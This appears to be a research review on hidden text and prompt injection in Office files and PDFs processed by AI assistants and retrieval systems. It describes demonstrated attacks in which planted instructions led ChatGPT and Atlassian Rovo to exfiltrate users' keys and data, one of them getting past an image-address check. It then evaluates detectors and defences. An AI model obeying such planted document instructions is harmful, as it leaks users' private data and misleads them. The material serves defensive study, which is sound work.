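The attacks succeeded in 75% of attempts on the chat assistants and 54% of those on the coding agents, but the two groups had different tasks, so the comparison is rough. Li also used only a few documents for each attack. The results are good evidence that these products can fail this way, but they don't measure how often an attacker would succeed with other files. The figures for dropped text are especially hard to interpret for chat assistants, because a summary can leave out a limit that the assistant did read.

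Some of the same products miss footers even without an attack. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested three chat websites in April and May 2026 with questions about ordinary Office files. GPT-5.5 scored 36% on Word footers and 17% on headers, and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0% and 8%. Both scored at least 96% on ordinary text, so a user who checked a few paragraphs would have no reason to suspect a problem. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 80% on footers.

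Gemini did badly on footers in both studies. In Li's test, ChatGPT always reported the limit in the footer, while Claude missed it in six of ten attempts. Claude did better than ChatGPT in the Microsoft study, but that study had only 13 questions about footers, and either product may have changed over the summer, so neither test is a sound basis for choosing between the two.

### Why an injection detector finds nothing

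A prompt injection detector looks for instructions to a model, and none of Li's five files contains any. The false certification is an ordinary statement, "unauthorized" is an ordinary word, and the slide contains only words that a reader can see. If an extractor drops a footer, the detector can't examine it.

Checking the extracted total against the spreadsheet would not help, because the extractor copied the stored value correctly. The model is also unlikely to detect the error. Li took MarkItDown's text from four of the files, excluding the slide, and asked GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 a neutral question about each. All three models gave the false reading in all ten attempts on every file. With text from clean versions of the files, every answer was correct.

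Claude Opus 5.5 even checked the inflated total against the individual items, but they added up because the extractor had returned the items unscaled as well. Li had told the models to use only the extracted text, so this experiment isolates the effect of extraction and doesn't show what a model would do with access to the original file.

### Why some systems did better

Li could see which tools the coding agents used. Copilot CLI and Codex, which were misled most often, relied on the text from standard extraction tools, while Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the files and inspected their parts. In the number format test, Antigravity sometimes pointed out that the cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000. Omitting a single step was still enough to cause a failure. For example, the pressure limit in the footer misled Antigravity every time.

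Li concludes that the route a file takes to the model matters more than the model. But in a further test on Notion, a document application that lets users choose the model, the choice made a large difference. With Kimi K3 or DeepSeek-V4-Pro, all five attacks succeeded every time. With GLM-5.3-max, four did, and with Grok-4.6-xhigh, none did. All four models started with extracted text, but Grok also used an image of the document, as GLM did for the file with the footer. A model can therefore protect the user if it uses more than the extracted text and the application allows it to.

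### Twenty-one ways to mislead an extractor

Earlier studies of Word files, such as the tests of retrieval loaders by Castagnaro and colleagues, began with a list of known tricks. *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, August 2026) started from the Office specification instead. The team included both researchers behind the study of 25 PDF gaps and used a similar method.

The researchers had a language model go through the specification and suggest features that Office and an extractor might handle differently. It suggested 639 candidates, and the researchers built working test files for 542. In 412 of these, Office displayed the harmless text and not the planted text. In 163 of the 412, at least one of 13 extraction tools returned the planted text. Removing 104 duplicates and 38 files outside the study's scope left 21 distinct constructions: 12 in Excel, eight in Word and one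 in PowerPoint.

The table groups them by what goes wrong. The last column is the average share of suitable tools that returned the planted text.

| What goes wrong | Constructions | Example | Tools misled |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool returns a stored value that Office doesn't display | 5 | The saved result of a formula | 93% |
| The tool returns text or objects that Office hides | 3 | Hidden text in Word | 83% |
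| The tool ignores a setting that hides part of a file | 6 | A hidden sheet | 75% |
| The tool flattens the layout | 2 | A value covered by a merged cell | 50% |
| The tool reads an alternative version meant for other software | 2 | A substitute for a newer feature | 28% |
| The tool treats supporting information as content | 3 | The description of an image | 19% |

An Excel cell can store both a formula and the result from the last time a program calculated it. In one test file, Excel recalculated the formula and displayed 57,299, while all eight spreadsheet extractors returned the saved result, 92,874. This mismatch can fool someone who knows to look for hidden text. The tools disagreed much more on Word files, where only hidden text, out of eight constructions, misled every tool.

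MarkItDown returned the planted text in 17 of the 21 constructions and Tika in 16. Among the Word extractors, python-docx appears safest by this measure, since it returned planted text in only one of the eight Word constructions. The study did not count visible text that a tool left out, however. Li's results show that python-docx, which reads less of the file, also dropped six kinds of visible text.

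Liu and colleagues then made 210 realistic documents from financial reports and tested them on four APIs and seven chat websites. Across 8,400 attempts, the APIs reported the planted fact 48% (GLM 5.2) to 76% (Kimi K2.6) of the time. Twenty of the 21 constructions worked on at least one service. When the researchers removed the planted text, none of the 840 answers contained it. In 98% of cases, a service gave the same result for a document all ten times.

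Like Li, they found that a model's exposure depended on the route a file took to reach it. Three Claude models that received files through the same document-reading software were exposed to the same 16 constructions. GLM's website was exposed to five constructions that its API was not, although both advertised the same model.

Updating the extractor can change which text it returns. Version 3.8.3 of pandoc, a document converter, always missed text that an author had placed off the page in Word, while version 3.10 always returned it. After a routine upgrade, an assistant could start quoting this text even though neither the document nor the model had changed.

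Many applications depend on the same few tools. The researchers read the source code of 16 open-source projects for building AI agents and RAG systems. Four used MarkItDown by default, and LangChain and LlamaIndex relied on the same three libraries for Office files. A weakness in one of these tools may affect several products, although the researchers did not test the projects.

### Where the two studies disagree

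Li found that Tika applied the number format in the budget, but Liu and colleagues found Tika exposed to both of their number-format constructions. Li's format scaled the number, while those of Liu and colleagues replaced it with fixed text or a blank. Tika may handle some formats and not others, so switching to Tika would correct the budget but might not stop an attacker who used a different format.

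The studies also give different figures for ordinary files. Li found hidden text in 7% of Word documents and hidden sheets in 6% of spreadsheets. Liu and colleagues, who sampled 2,000 files per format, found each in under 2%. The collections differed, and neither was made up of business correspondence. A company that wants to review every Word file with hidden text would have to check about 70 out of 1,000 files at Li's rate and fewer than 20 at Liu's.

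Some disagreements between the studies are about which text a person sees. Li treats speaker notes as unseen because a slide show does not display them. Liu and colleagues left them out of their study because PowerPoint displays them in a separate area during editing. The Microsoft benchmark requires an assistant to read speaker notes, and Gemini scored 0% on the five questions about them. The two attack studies also disagree about spreadsheet page headers. Li counts them as visible text that extractors drop, while Liu and colleagues count them as unseen, because Excel's normal view does not display them, and report that extractors return them.

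A company has to decide which text belongs in its index before it can judge whether an extractor works correctly. Speaker notes may contain most of the explanation in a training presentation, so leaving them out would make the assistant less useful. In a supplier's sales presentation, the notes could contain claims the audience never saw.

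## What have such files done in working retrieval systems and assistants?

To do harm, hidden text must reach a language model after extraction, and the model must act on it. In 2025, Castagnaro and colleagues tested both stages in their study of data loaders, the components that RAG frameworks use to open files and extract their text.

The researchers tried 19 techniques on five popular loaders, using Word, HTML and PDF files. Some were forms of Content Obfuscation, which garbles the extracted text but leaves it readable to a person, for example by using lookalike letters from another alphabet. The others were forms of Content Injection, which adds text that a person can't see, such as transparent words. The study's code repository, pajola's *PhantomText Toolkit*, also lists invisible characters and reversed writing direction as kinds of obfuscation. In the supplier's contract, obfuscation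 could keep a search from finding the expiry date, although the lawyer could still read it easily.

The attacks succeeded in 74.4% of 357 scenarios. These scenarios tested only the loaders, so the figure measures how often the extracted text was wrong. The share of wrong answers could be much lower. The researchers then attacked six complete RAG systems, including pipelines they could inspect and hosted services such as Google's NotebookLM and OpenAI's Assistants. They report high success rates there too, and say the attacks bypassed filters.

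In the later tests on commercial services, PDFs and Office files also changed many answers, but the researchers supplied one file and asked about it. In a company's index, a planted sentence competes with every other passage for retrieval.

### From extracted text to a changed answer

Cleaning may remove the planted text before it can have any effect. In *IntraGuard*, a study of hidden text in academic manuscripts, Ma, Su and colleagues (2026) explain that chatbots commonly cut off the end of long documents and remove repeated text, headers and watermarks. In their tests, an instruction hidden at the bottom of the last page worked only 5% to 16% of the time, depending on the action requested. This may be partly because the end was cut off, although some chatbots also discarded the text because it was transparent.

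Splitting the document can then cut an instruction in two, and a search may not return it. Searches are more likely to miss commands than false facts. For example, a passage made up mainly of orders to a language model has little in common with a question about prices, but a false price would match the question as well as a real one.

Chang, Bao and colleagues, in *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, measured how much protection this gives. Retrieval systems usually compare a question's vector q with a passage's vector d by cosine similarity, which ranges from −1 to 1:

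sim(q, d) = (q · d) ÷ (|q| × |d|)

If the system passes the five best matches to the model, a planted passage reaches it only if fewer than five genuine passages score higher. The researchers used 11 public collections of 26,000 to 8.8 million documents. For each of 100 ordinary questions per collection, they added one document containing a plain instruction. This document never reached the top five in any collection. In one test, such instructions scored as low as about −0.1, while the fifth-best genuine document in one of the easier collections averaged about 0.64.

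The result is less reassuring for a contract than it may seem, because the planted document contained only the instruction. If an attacker hides a short command in a paragraph about prices, the pipeline will probably put both in the same passage, and a question about prices could then retrieve the command too. Chang and colleagues also showed that an attacker who can predict the question can add a little text that brings even an unrelated instruction into the top five results nearly every time. This was harder when the collection already had many documents on the subject, and it often failed when the attacker had prepared the text for a different embedding model.

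The instruction often changed the system's answer once it was retrieved. The researchers told models to answer "yes" to every question, and the success rate ranged from 10% to 100% depending on the model and the collection. Most were small models that are now old.

*When the Spec Sheet Lies* (2026), a study of models that write compliance documents, reports that instructions inside a source document succeeded 57.0% of the time, compared with 73.2% when the researchers added them directly to the prompt. Attempts to override the model's task from inside a document worked 37% of the time and attempts to extract private data 58%, while attempts to make the model state something false worked most often.

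The chance that a planted instruction changes a particular answer is therefore a product of several probabilities, each of which assumes that the text survived the step before:

P(changed answer) = P(extracted) × P(kept) × P(retrieved) × P(followed)

Suppose an extractor returns the instruction 75% of the time, cleaning and splitting leave it intact 90% of the time, a buyer's question retrieves it 5% of the time, and the model follows it 60% of the time. The chance of a changed answer is then about 2%. If the buyer instead uploads the file and asks for a summary, no retrieval is needed, and the chance is about 40%. The 2% is for a single question, however, and an indexed document could change the answer to any question that anyone asks.

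Few studies report these steps separately. *Hidden-in-Plain-Text* (2026), a benchmark for RAG systems, measures how planted text changes the search rankings and, separately, how often it changes the answer. It mainly covers web content, with only a small set of PDFs and vector images.

### Why checking the user's message is not enough

Some applications screen what the user types for prompt injection. When a buyer asks how long a supplier's prices hold, the filter correctly finds nothing wrong. The application adds the retrieved passages to the prompt after that check, so an instruction hidden in them goes unexamined unless the operator screens them too.

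The document can also make a bad answer look well supported. *Security and Privacy in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* warns that retrieved text can appear to justify a response that breaks the operator's rules. The buyer would see a citation to a real contract from a real supplier.

Screening the passages would still miss a false statement that contains no instruction, such as the claim of security certification that Li hid in a Word report.

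### Documents that made assistants send out private data

In the best-known public cases, files did more than cause wrong answers. In 2025, the security company Zenity attacked Connectors, a ChatGPT feature that searches a user's accounts on other services, such as Google Drive. Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* describes a document with an instruction in tiny white text. When a user uploaded the document and asked for a summary, ChatGPT searched the user's Drive for API keys, which are passwords that programs use, and put them in the web address of an image. Displaying the image sent the keys to a server the researchers could monitor.

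ChatGPT checked image addresses before loading them, and this check blocked the researchers' first attempt. The attack worked after they moved the image to a well-known hosting service that the check accepted.

This was a demonstration, and accounts differ on what the victim had to do. The Decoder's *An invisible prompt in a Google Doc made ChatGPT access data* reports that sharing the document with somebody was enough. In Zenity's account, the user uploads the file and makes a request, and the attack is "0-click" only because the user need do nothing more after that. Zenity adds that a dishonest employee could plant instructions in documents a company already trusts, which would matter more for an internal retrieval system than a stranger's upload.

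In 2026, PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* demonstrated a similar attack on Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's workplace software. A user uploaded a guide with a hidden instruction and asked Rovo to organise some tickets in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker. Rovo searched Jira and the company wiki as requested, but also added what it found to a web address belonging to the attacker and opened that address. A user who returned to the chat later would see only the suggested ticket changes.

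Turning off web search for the whole organisation did not stop the attack, because that setting did not remove Rovo's tool for opening web addresses. PromptArmor reported the problem to Atlassian on May 23, 2026. Atlassian replied two days later with thanks and a case number, but did not answer two further messages. PromptArmor published its findings on August 5, when Rovo was still vulnerable.

The Hacker News (2026) found no update to PromptArmor's report by August 8 and could not confirm a fix. On July 8, Atlassian had fixed a separate flaw in which a malicious link gave Rovo an attacker's instructions. The Hacker News notes that Rovo could leak only data the signed-in user was allowed to see. That can still be a lot of data in a company where one account has access to several connected services.

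In both demonstrations, the user gave the assistant the file directly, so the hidden text did not have to be retrieved from a large collection. PromptArmor says the instruction could also arrive through a support ticket or a connected service, but its published example used an upload. Both attacks also required an assistant that could read private data and contact an outside server. Without either ability, the manufacturer's purchasing assistant could still quote a false price, but it could not leak data this way.

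### Words that appear when an image shrinks

Hidden instructions can be in a file's images as well as its text. Many AI systems shrink large images before a model processes them, and the security company Trail of Bits showed in 2025 that the smaller image can contain words that are not visible in the original. The software calculates each pixel of the smaller image from several pixels in the original, so an attacker can choose the original pixels to make words appear only when the image is shrunk.

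The most serious demonstration in Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* used Gemini CLI, Google's command-line assistant. When a user supplied a harmless-looking image, the assistant emailed data from the user's Google Calendar to the attacker. It did not ask for confirmation because the researchers had connected it to Zapier, a service that links applications, with a default configuration that approved every action automatically.

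The researchers also got hidden text to the model through Gemini's website, Google Assistant on an Android phone and the AI assistant Genspark. Vertex AI Studio, Google's tool for developers, showed the user the original image but gave the model the smaller one. Products shrink images by different methods, so the researchers had to identify each product's method first.

All of these tests were on assistants. A retrieval pipeline that shrinks scanned pages before reading them could presumably index words that were never visible on the page, but that would depend on how it shrinks them and whether the words were large enough to read. The finding also limits the protection that Gemini's chat website seemed to get from reading short PDFs as images, because a page image is safer than extracted text only if the model gets the same image as the user.

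### A banking report that promoted its publisher

Hidden instructions have also appeared in a published business document. richturrin's *I Found a Prompt Injection Attack* describes a report by the company RWA.io on tokenized deposits, a digital form of bank deposit. The cover and page 9 contained instructions in transparent text for models to present RWA.io as the leading platform and recommend it.

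The newsletter's author had already written about the report without noticing the hidden text. Pilsoo Kim, a researcher at a Korean payments institute, discovered it after converting the PDF to plain text for a research database. RWA.io's chief executive said the company had not known about the text, accepted that it was "accountable", and was looking for the source. The newsletter's author suspects an outside editor or marketing agency, but no one has confirmed who added it.

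The author then uploaded the report to four assistants and asked which company was the recommended solution or leading source in the field. SuperGrok, ChatGPT and Claude named RWA.io, but Claude also warned that the file contained hidden instructions to promote the company. Gemini named a different organisation.

This was a real use of hidden instructions, but the test is weak evidence that they worked. The author designed the question to match the hidden text and did not try a copy of the report without it. Even without the hidden text, a model might well name RWA.io, because RWA.io wrote the report. Nobody knows how many people received a slanted summary before Kim found the text.

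### Hidden instructions in peer review

The largest real use among these cases was by the organisers of ICML, a major machine learning conference. For 2026, they let reviewers choose between two policies, one of which banned any use of language models. To enforce the ban, they hid an instruction in the PDF of every submitted paper, telling a model to include two particular phrases in its review (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026, *On Violations of LLM Review Policies*). A reviewer who uploaded the paper to a chatbot and copied the result would probably submit both phrases without knowing why they were there.

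For each paper, ICML's organisers drew the two phrases at random from a list of 170,000, which allows about 14 billion pairs, so nobody could guess a paper's pair in advance. The chance that a human reviewer would write both phrases by coincidence depends on how common they are. Ma and colleagues found the everyday expressions "In summary" and "Specifically" together in about 45 of 90,034 reviews (0.05%) from another conference. With longer phrases, the rate fell to zero. The organisers also had a person check every flagged review, partly to exclude reviewers who had only mentioned the hidden text.

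The organisers flagged 795 reviews, about 1% of the total, by 506 reviewers who had agreed not to use a language model. Each paper had a designated reviewer, and the organisers rejected the paper if that person broke the ban. This led to 497 rejections, about 2% of all submissions. The organisers also removed 51 reviewers who had used a model for more than half of their reviews. Ma and colleagues put the number of penalised reviewers at 398, but the organisers' account should be more reliable.

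This is better evidence that hidden text works in ordinary use than a laboratory test would be. Hundreds of people, many of them presumably experts in machine learning, gave a PDF to an assistant of their choice and passed on the result without noticing the added phrases. In the organisers' tests shortly before the submission deadline, most models followed the instruction more than 80% of the time.

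The method's success rate at ICML is unknown, because nobody knows how many reviewers broke the ban without being caught. The method was public for almost the entire review period, and Agarwal and colleagues say it may have caught only the most careless cases. Ma and colleagues cite an estimate by the detection company Pangram that language models wrote 21% of the reviews at ICLR 2026, another machine learning conference. That estimate isn't directly comparable with ICML's figure, since ICML flagged only reviewers who had promised not to use a model.

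### IntraGuard

Ma and colleagues developed IntraGuard to make this kind of protection harder to remove. Their software hides instructions throughout a manuscript before the organisers send it to reviewers. Some tell a chatbot to refuse to review the paper or to display a warning. Others let it write the review but tell it to include marker phrases in it, as ICML did.

Between January and March 2026, the researchers tested the software on 120 papers from 12 conferences and journals, using the websites of five chatbots. Including tests of four older methods, there were 17,844 cases. The table shows how often the hidden text worked, in per cent, for the best IntraGuard method and the best older method.

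| Chatbot and model | Older method, refusal | Older method, phrases | IntraGuard, refusal | IntraGuard, phrases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3-Max | 70 | 48 | 100 | 98 |
| Qwen Chat, Qwen3.5-Plus | 54 | 69 | 91 | 100 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.1 | 62 | 62 | 60 | 100 |
| ChatGPT, GPT-5.2 | 25 | 77 | 40 | 42 |
| SuperGrok, Grok-4.1 | 26 | 46 | 62 | 78 |
| Kimi, Kimi-K2.5 | 0 | 0 | 97 | 92 |
| Doubao, Doubao-Seed-2.0 | 0 | 0 | 85 | 82 |
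| Average | 34 | 43 | 76 | 84 |

The older method scored zero on Kimi and Doubao because both discard fully transparent text during extraction, so its instruction never reached the model. Qwen Chat similarly ignored text beyond the edge of the page. These chatbots still followed IntraGuard's instructions, which suggests that their filters removed one kind of hidden text but missed others.

Success in ChatGPT depended partly on the model. Averaged over all seven methods, it fell from 39% with GPT-5.1 to 19% with GPT-5.2 for refusals, and from 57% to 39% for phrases. The researchers read the responses and found that GPT-5.2 more often identified the hidden text as malicious and declined to follow it. This safety improvement weakened the conference's protection, because a model cannot reliably tell an organiser's hidden instruction from an attacker's.

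Asking a chatbot to include phrases generally worked better than asking it to refuse, probably because it can add two phrases and still do what the reviewer asked. But the phrases are easier to lose. In a test with 12 papers on Doubao, they survived in only one or two cases after the chatbot reworded its review.

The manuscripts looked the same in all six PDF readers and browsers the researchers tried, and searching and annotating still worked, though one method interfered slightly with copying text. Hidden instructions might disturb a blind reviewer who uses a screen reader. If a protected manuscript later entered a research library's retrieval system, an instruction meant for dishonest reviewers could affect the summary the system gives an honest reader.

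### How much real harm is documented?

None of these cases shows a criminal using a document to steal data from a real organisation through an AI assistant. Zenity, PromptArmor and Trail of Bits staged their attacks to show what was possible. The banking report contained a real attempt to influence readers, but its effect is unknown. The rejection of papers at ICML was a definite consequence, which the organisers intended.

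Incident databases can make the record look worse than it is. The OECD's *ChatGPT Connectors Vulnerability Enables Zero-Click Data Theft via Poisoned Documents* (2025), an entry in its AI incident monitor with an AI-generated summary, says that researchers demonstrated the attack. But the entry's explanation of the event's classification says that somebody exploited ChatGPT "to cause harm". A count of such entries would include this security test among real thefts.

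Some harm has probably also gone unrecorded. The Hacker News points out that neither of the two reports on Rovo mentions an attack on a real organisation, but this does not establish that none occurred. The Rovo demonstration left no sign in the chat, and the only record of the stolen data was in the attacker's server logs. The banking report reached readers with its hidden text intact, and one researcher found that text because they happened to need the PDF as plain text.

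A false answer would be even harder to trace. If a buyer ordered at a price that appeared only in the extracted text, the company might blame the model, the supplier or the buyer. It would find the cause only by comparing the stored passage with the page.

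## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

A company can compare the passages extracted from a document with the original page before indexing it, which can catch an error such as a wrong price before a buyer orders. It can also reject some files on arrival and limit what the model does with the text it receives. These measures take processing time or delay harmless documents, and some remove content the assistant needs.

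### Checks when a file arrives

The easiest precaution is to accept few formats. GCSB's *Content Filtering* (2025), a chapter of the New Zealand government's security manual, advises agencies to list the file types they need and block everything else. Its example is an email filter that admits only Office documents and PDFs. The *File Upload Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes web security advice, also recommends listing allowed types and warns against blocking only certain types.

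A short list of allowed file types would keep strangers' files away from parsers that the purchasing assistant doesn't need, provided the system checks each file's detected type as well as its extension. It would not stop a misleading price list, because suppliers normally send price lists as PDFs or Office files, which the list would have to allow.

The pipeline can also compare a file's extension, declared type and content, and quarantine the file if they disagree. GCSB requires agencies to hold back or discard anything a filter flags as suspicious until a trusted person other than the sender approves it. None of these three clues is enough on its own, and OWASP warns that bypassing a magic number check is "pretty common and easy".

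Neither guide measures how many harmless files this comparison would delay. The number could be large at first, because some Windows computers label every CSV file as an Excel workbook. A pipeline can avoid many of these delays by treating equivalent MIME types as a match and accepting known labelling errors like this one, as long as it chooses the parser based on the file's content. A match is also weak evidence that a file is safe, because a polyglot can pass the comparison unless the pipeline rebuilds the file, and a few edited bytes can cause a detector to misidentify a file if the detector lacks a defence like Gmail's secret key.

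GCSB also advises agencies to block any file that a filter cannot inspect, raise an alert, and have a procedure for legitimate exceptions. A retrieval system needs the alert as much as the block, because if nobody reads it, a quarantined contract can be missing from search results without anyone noticing.

Some advice about malware does not carry over to retrieval. GCSB considers converting a file to another format, for example by turning slides into images or PDFs into plain text, safer than removing its suspicious parts. Either conversion can remove malicious code, but converting a PDF to plain text can also let a false price into the index, whereas an image of a slide keeps what the audience would see.

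### Searching for known hiding methods

Once the pipeline has accepted a file, it can look for features that attackers use to hide text. OpenDataLoader was the only publicly available extractor in Liu and Ming's test that advertised built-in protection against prompt injection in PDFs. Its filters removed text that was almost too small to see, text flattened to zero height and text on a switched-off layer. They missed the other eight kinds of hidden text, including white text on a white page and text underneath a drawing. They also did nothing about false Unicode tables, which involve no hidden text.

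Liu and Ming wrote a scanner that examines a PDF's structure before extraction. It looks for features that can make the extracted text differ from the visible page, such as replacement text or a font without a Unicode table, and ignores the meaning of the words. It flagged all 25 of their test files, but they had written each rule for the gap it detected, so the result is not independent evidence.

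They also tried the scanner on seven files made with another team's toolkit for hiding prompts in PDFs. It flagged five. The two it missed used the file's metadata and invisible Unicode characters, which the scanner was not designed to find.

The researchers ran the scanner on 5,000 PDFs from the web and 4,722 academic papers to see how often it would flag ordinary documents. The table gives the share of files flagged. A finding is "strong" if the feature directly changes the extracted text or closely matches a known gap.

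| Type of gap | Web, any finding | Web, strong | Academic, any finding | Academic, strong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared text | 0.46% | 0.46% | 0.02% | 0.02% |
| Hidden text | 0.48% | 0.28% | 0.11% | 0.04% |
| Reading order | 1.53% | 0% | 3.08% | 0% |
| Font fallback | 0.24% | 0.24% | 6.81% | 6.81% |

The high figure for fonts in academic papers comes mostly from LaTeX's missing Unicode tables. The researchers inspected 30 of these papers and found nothing malicious. They therefore recommend using the scanner to choose files for closer examination, not to block them. The scanner averaged under 0.3 seconds per academic paper, while rendering the pages and running OCR took more than 20 seconds.

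The same approach is less useful for some Office features. Liu and colleagues wrote a rule for each of their 21 constructions and ran the rules on 4,263 ordinary files. At least one construction appeared in 17.5% of the files. Sixteen constructions were rare enough for a flag to be worth investigating. The other five, including image descriptions and hidden columns, are too common for their presence alone to mean much.

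Deleting hidden text would not solve the problem either, because many of these constructions, such as an outdated formula result, do not rely on hidden text. Liu and colleagues suggest flagging the rare constructions and having extractors label the source of each piece of text, so that software can check the common constructions in context. They have not built such a system.

### Checking suspicious words against the page

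*PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a detector that does not depend on how an attacker hid the text. It searches the extracted text for passages that resemble any of a short list of stock phrases, such as requests for a favourable review. For each match, it crops the smallest area of the page that should contain the passage and runs OCR on that image. If OCR does not find the suspicious words, the detector reports them as hidden.

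Both steps are necessary, because a search for commands alone would flag an article about prompt injection, which may quote many of them openly. Running OCR only on suspicious passages also saves time. PhantomLint blurs low-contrast areas before running OCR, because the software could otherwise read almost-white text that a person would miss.

PhantomLint found the instruction in all 26 documents that Murray made to test different hiding methods. Murray then collected 119 real documents containing instructions to language models, mostly CVs and academic papers. PhantomLint detected all 113 with hidden instructions and ignored the six with visible instructions. This was a fairly easy test, because Murray had found most of the documents by searching the web for common phrases, some of which were also on PhantomLint's list. PhantomLint's first step could miss an instruction in unfamiliar words,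 and would miss a false price, which does not resemble a command.

PhantomLint raised three alarms on 3,257 papers accepted by ICML in 2025, all of them false. The alarms came from OCR errors, two in reading letters outside the English alphabet and one in reading very small print. A manufacturer with suppliers in several countries might therefore get more false alarms. Murray chose these papers because ICML's organisers had reported finding hidden prompts in some of them. PhantomLint found none, so either the authors had since removed the prompts or PhantomLint missed them.

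PhantomLint took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, or about 62 hours for the whole collection.

### Combining wording and layout

A detector can also learn to recognise hidden instructions from examples. Thienpreecha and Subramanian generated 29,322 one-page PDFs for CrackedPDFs, a third of them with a hidden instruction. For many of the altered files, they made a harmless counterpart from the same original document, to make it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising a template.

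The test set had 973 altered files and 1,946 harmless ones. PromptGuard, which received only the extracted text, found 25% of the hidden instructions. Two models that used only the PDF's structure, such as the position, colour and size of its text, had F1 scores of 50% and 65%. A hybrid detector that used both the structure and the words had an F1 score of 96%. It missed two altered files and wrongly flagged 78 harmless ones, a false-alarm rate of 4%.

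Another model, which used only the words, classified every file correctly. Thienpreecha and Subramanian did not count this as a success, because the model had relied partly on artificial markers that their software put around each instruction. They removed those markers before giving the text to the hybrid detector, which scored the altered file higher than its harmless counterpart in all 973 pairs.

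The detector did worse on some hiding methods left out of its training. For instructions hidden as acrostics, which spell out a message with selected letters, it gave the altered file the higher score only 42% of the time, less than the 50% expected from guessing. For instructions in microscopic characters, it ranked every pair correctly but had a low F1 score against the full set of harmless files. The results support screening PDFs before extraction discards the layout, but they don't show how the detector would perform on a 40-page contract.

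### Reading the page as an image

A pipeline can avoid most hidden text by rendering each page as an image and reading it with OCR or a vision model. If a supplier's price list displays €40, the image will also show €40, even if the font's Unicode table maps those characters to different ones.

Gemini's chat website lost this protection on Liu and Ming's 120-page PDFs. Every attack that used declared or hidden text succeeded on those files, as did seven of the 11 other attacks. Image reading therefore protects users only if the service applies it to every document. A company that uses a hosted service can check for such changes by running the same test files, including some long ones, after each update. Liu and colleagues suggest similar tests for Office files.

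The main drawback is that reading page images is slow. Li estimates that it takes roughly 100 times as much computing as extracting text, based on running times of about 12 seconds per document for image reading and 63 milliseconds for MarkItDown. At those speeds, a single machine would need about two weeks to read 100,000 documents as images, but under two hours to extract their text. Li's method draws each document with two programs, so using only one would presumably be faster. The company would also need this extra time only when it indexed a document, not each time somebody asked a question.

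Reading images also introduces recognition errors, which affected even the best tool in the OHRBench test. If the software misreads a digit in a price, the buyer gets a wrong answer without any attack.

An image also keeps any instruction visible on the page. An attacker could put one in a long footnote that few people would read, and the model would still receive it. Trail of Bits showed that shrinking an image can reveal words that were not visible at full size.

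### How Prism reconstructs an Office document

Prism, a defence that Li built for Office files, tries to recover what a reader would see without drawing every page. This is often possible because the Office specification determines whether a word is hidden and how a number looks. Li writes the main process as a series of functions applied to the file f, starting with the innermost:

C(f) = serialize(order(display(visible(atoms(f)))))

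1. *Atoms* collects the pieces of text, cells and text boxes from the relevant parts of the file.
2. *Visible* removes whatever Office hides in its default view. For example, Prism removes white text only if the page behind it is also white, and keeps a footer only if the document uses it.
3. *Display* applies the formatting rules, so the budget total stored as 1,000,000 becomes 1,000.
4. *Order* puts the pieces in the order that the specification gives. The specification does not place Word's floating text boxes, so Prism treats boxes at nearly the same height as one line and reads them from left to right.
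5. *Serialize* joins the pieces into one text.

Prism renders the document when the file alone does not determine the layout, as with the boxes on a slide. LibreOffice and Apple's Quick Look each draw the document, and a vision model reads both images. If the two images give the same order, Prism uses it. Otherwise, it reports that the order is ambiguous.

Suppose a Word contract says "the contract is valid", with "not" in a floating text box that may appear between "is" and "valid". The meaning depends on where the reader's software draws the box. Li reports that MarkItDown leaves out the box and Docling moves it to the end of the paragraph. Prism would flag the sentence instead of choosing one meaning.

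The rendering step does not determine numbers or what is visible. One of the two programs misreads the budget's number format, so taking the total from its image would replace one wrong total with another.

A company can use Prism to replace its extractor or to check the extractor's output. Li recommends the checking mode for coding agents, because they choose their own tools. This mode ignores changes in the order of whole lines, since ordinary presentations often store their text out of order. It can therefore miss the slide that reverses who indemnifies whom, although Prism reads that slide correctly when it replaces the extractor.

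### Prism's results and running time

The three models in Li's extraction experiment answered correctly in every trial on the attack documents when they were given Prism's text. Li then made 28 more attack documents with different wording, values and hiding places. The models gave the false reading in all 84 answers based on an ordinary extractor's text and in none of the 84 based on Prism's.

These are strong results for the kinds of attack Prism was designed to stop. But Li built both the defence and the attacks, and the 28 new documents used the same four mechanisms as the originals. Nobody has yet published an independent attempt to defeat Prism.

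Li also tested the rendering step on 26 slide layouts. It recovered the correct order in all 14 that had one clear reading order, including eight attacks in which a slightly shifted box would have made the left-to-right rule produce the wrong order. The other 12 had features such as overlapping or rotated text. The two programs disagreed on only one of the 26, but both could make the same mistake when they agree.

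Prism takes about 0.5 milliseconds to read a document's markup, far less than MarkItDown, but rendering the document takes about another 12 seconds. Li estimates that 4% of spreadsheets, 21% of Word documents and 99% of presentations contain text that may need rendering. If Prism rendered all of these files, the average time would be about half a second for a spreadsheet, 2.5 seconds for a Word document and 12 seconds for a presentation. Prism would therefore avoid most of the rendering time for spreadsheets but almost none of it for presentations.

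Prism does not yet read text in Excel charts or the headers that Excel prints on each page, so using it as the only extractor could silently lose that text. In a separate test, half-point text got past both the markup stage and a version of the rendering step that read a PDF's text instead of its image. Li has not yet tested the normal version on text that small. Li describes applying number formats but does not mention recalculating formulas, so an outdated saved result might still reach the model.

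Even when Prism works perfectly, it can remove text that a company wants. It reproduces the default view, so it leaves out hidden worksheets, even those containing useful product codes.

### When most alarms are false

In its checking mode, Prism flagged five of 193 harmless Office files, or 2.6%. Some of these files contained text readers could not see, such as words beyond the edge of a slide, but nobody had put it there to deceive. Because the sample is small, the true rate could plausibly be from about 1% to 6%.

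The table shows how many alarms each rate would produce if a company checked 10,000 harmless files like those in the test.

| Check | Harmless files tested | Share flagged | Flags per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhantomLint | 3,257 academic papers | 0.09% | 9 |
| Liu and Ming's scanner, strong hidden-text findings | 5,000 web PDFs | 0.28% | 28 |
| Prism, checking mode | 193 Office files | 2.6% | 259 |
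| CrackedPDFs hybrid detector | 1,946 generated PDFs | 4.0% | 401 |
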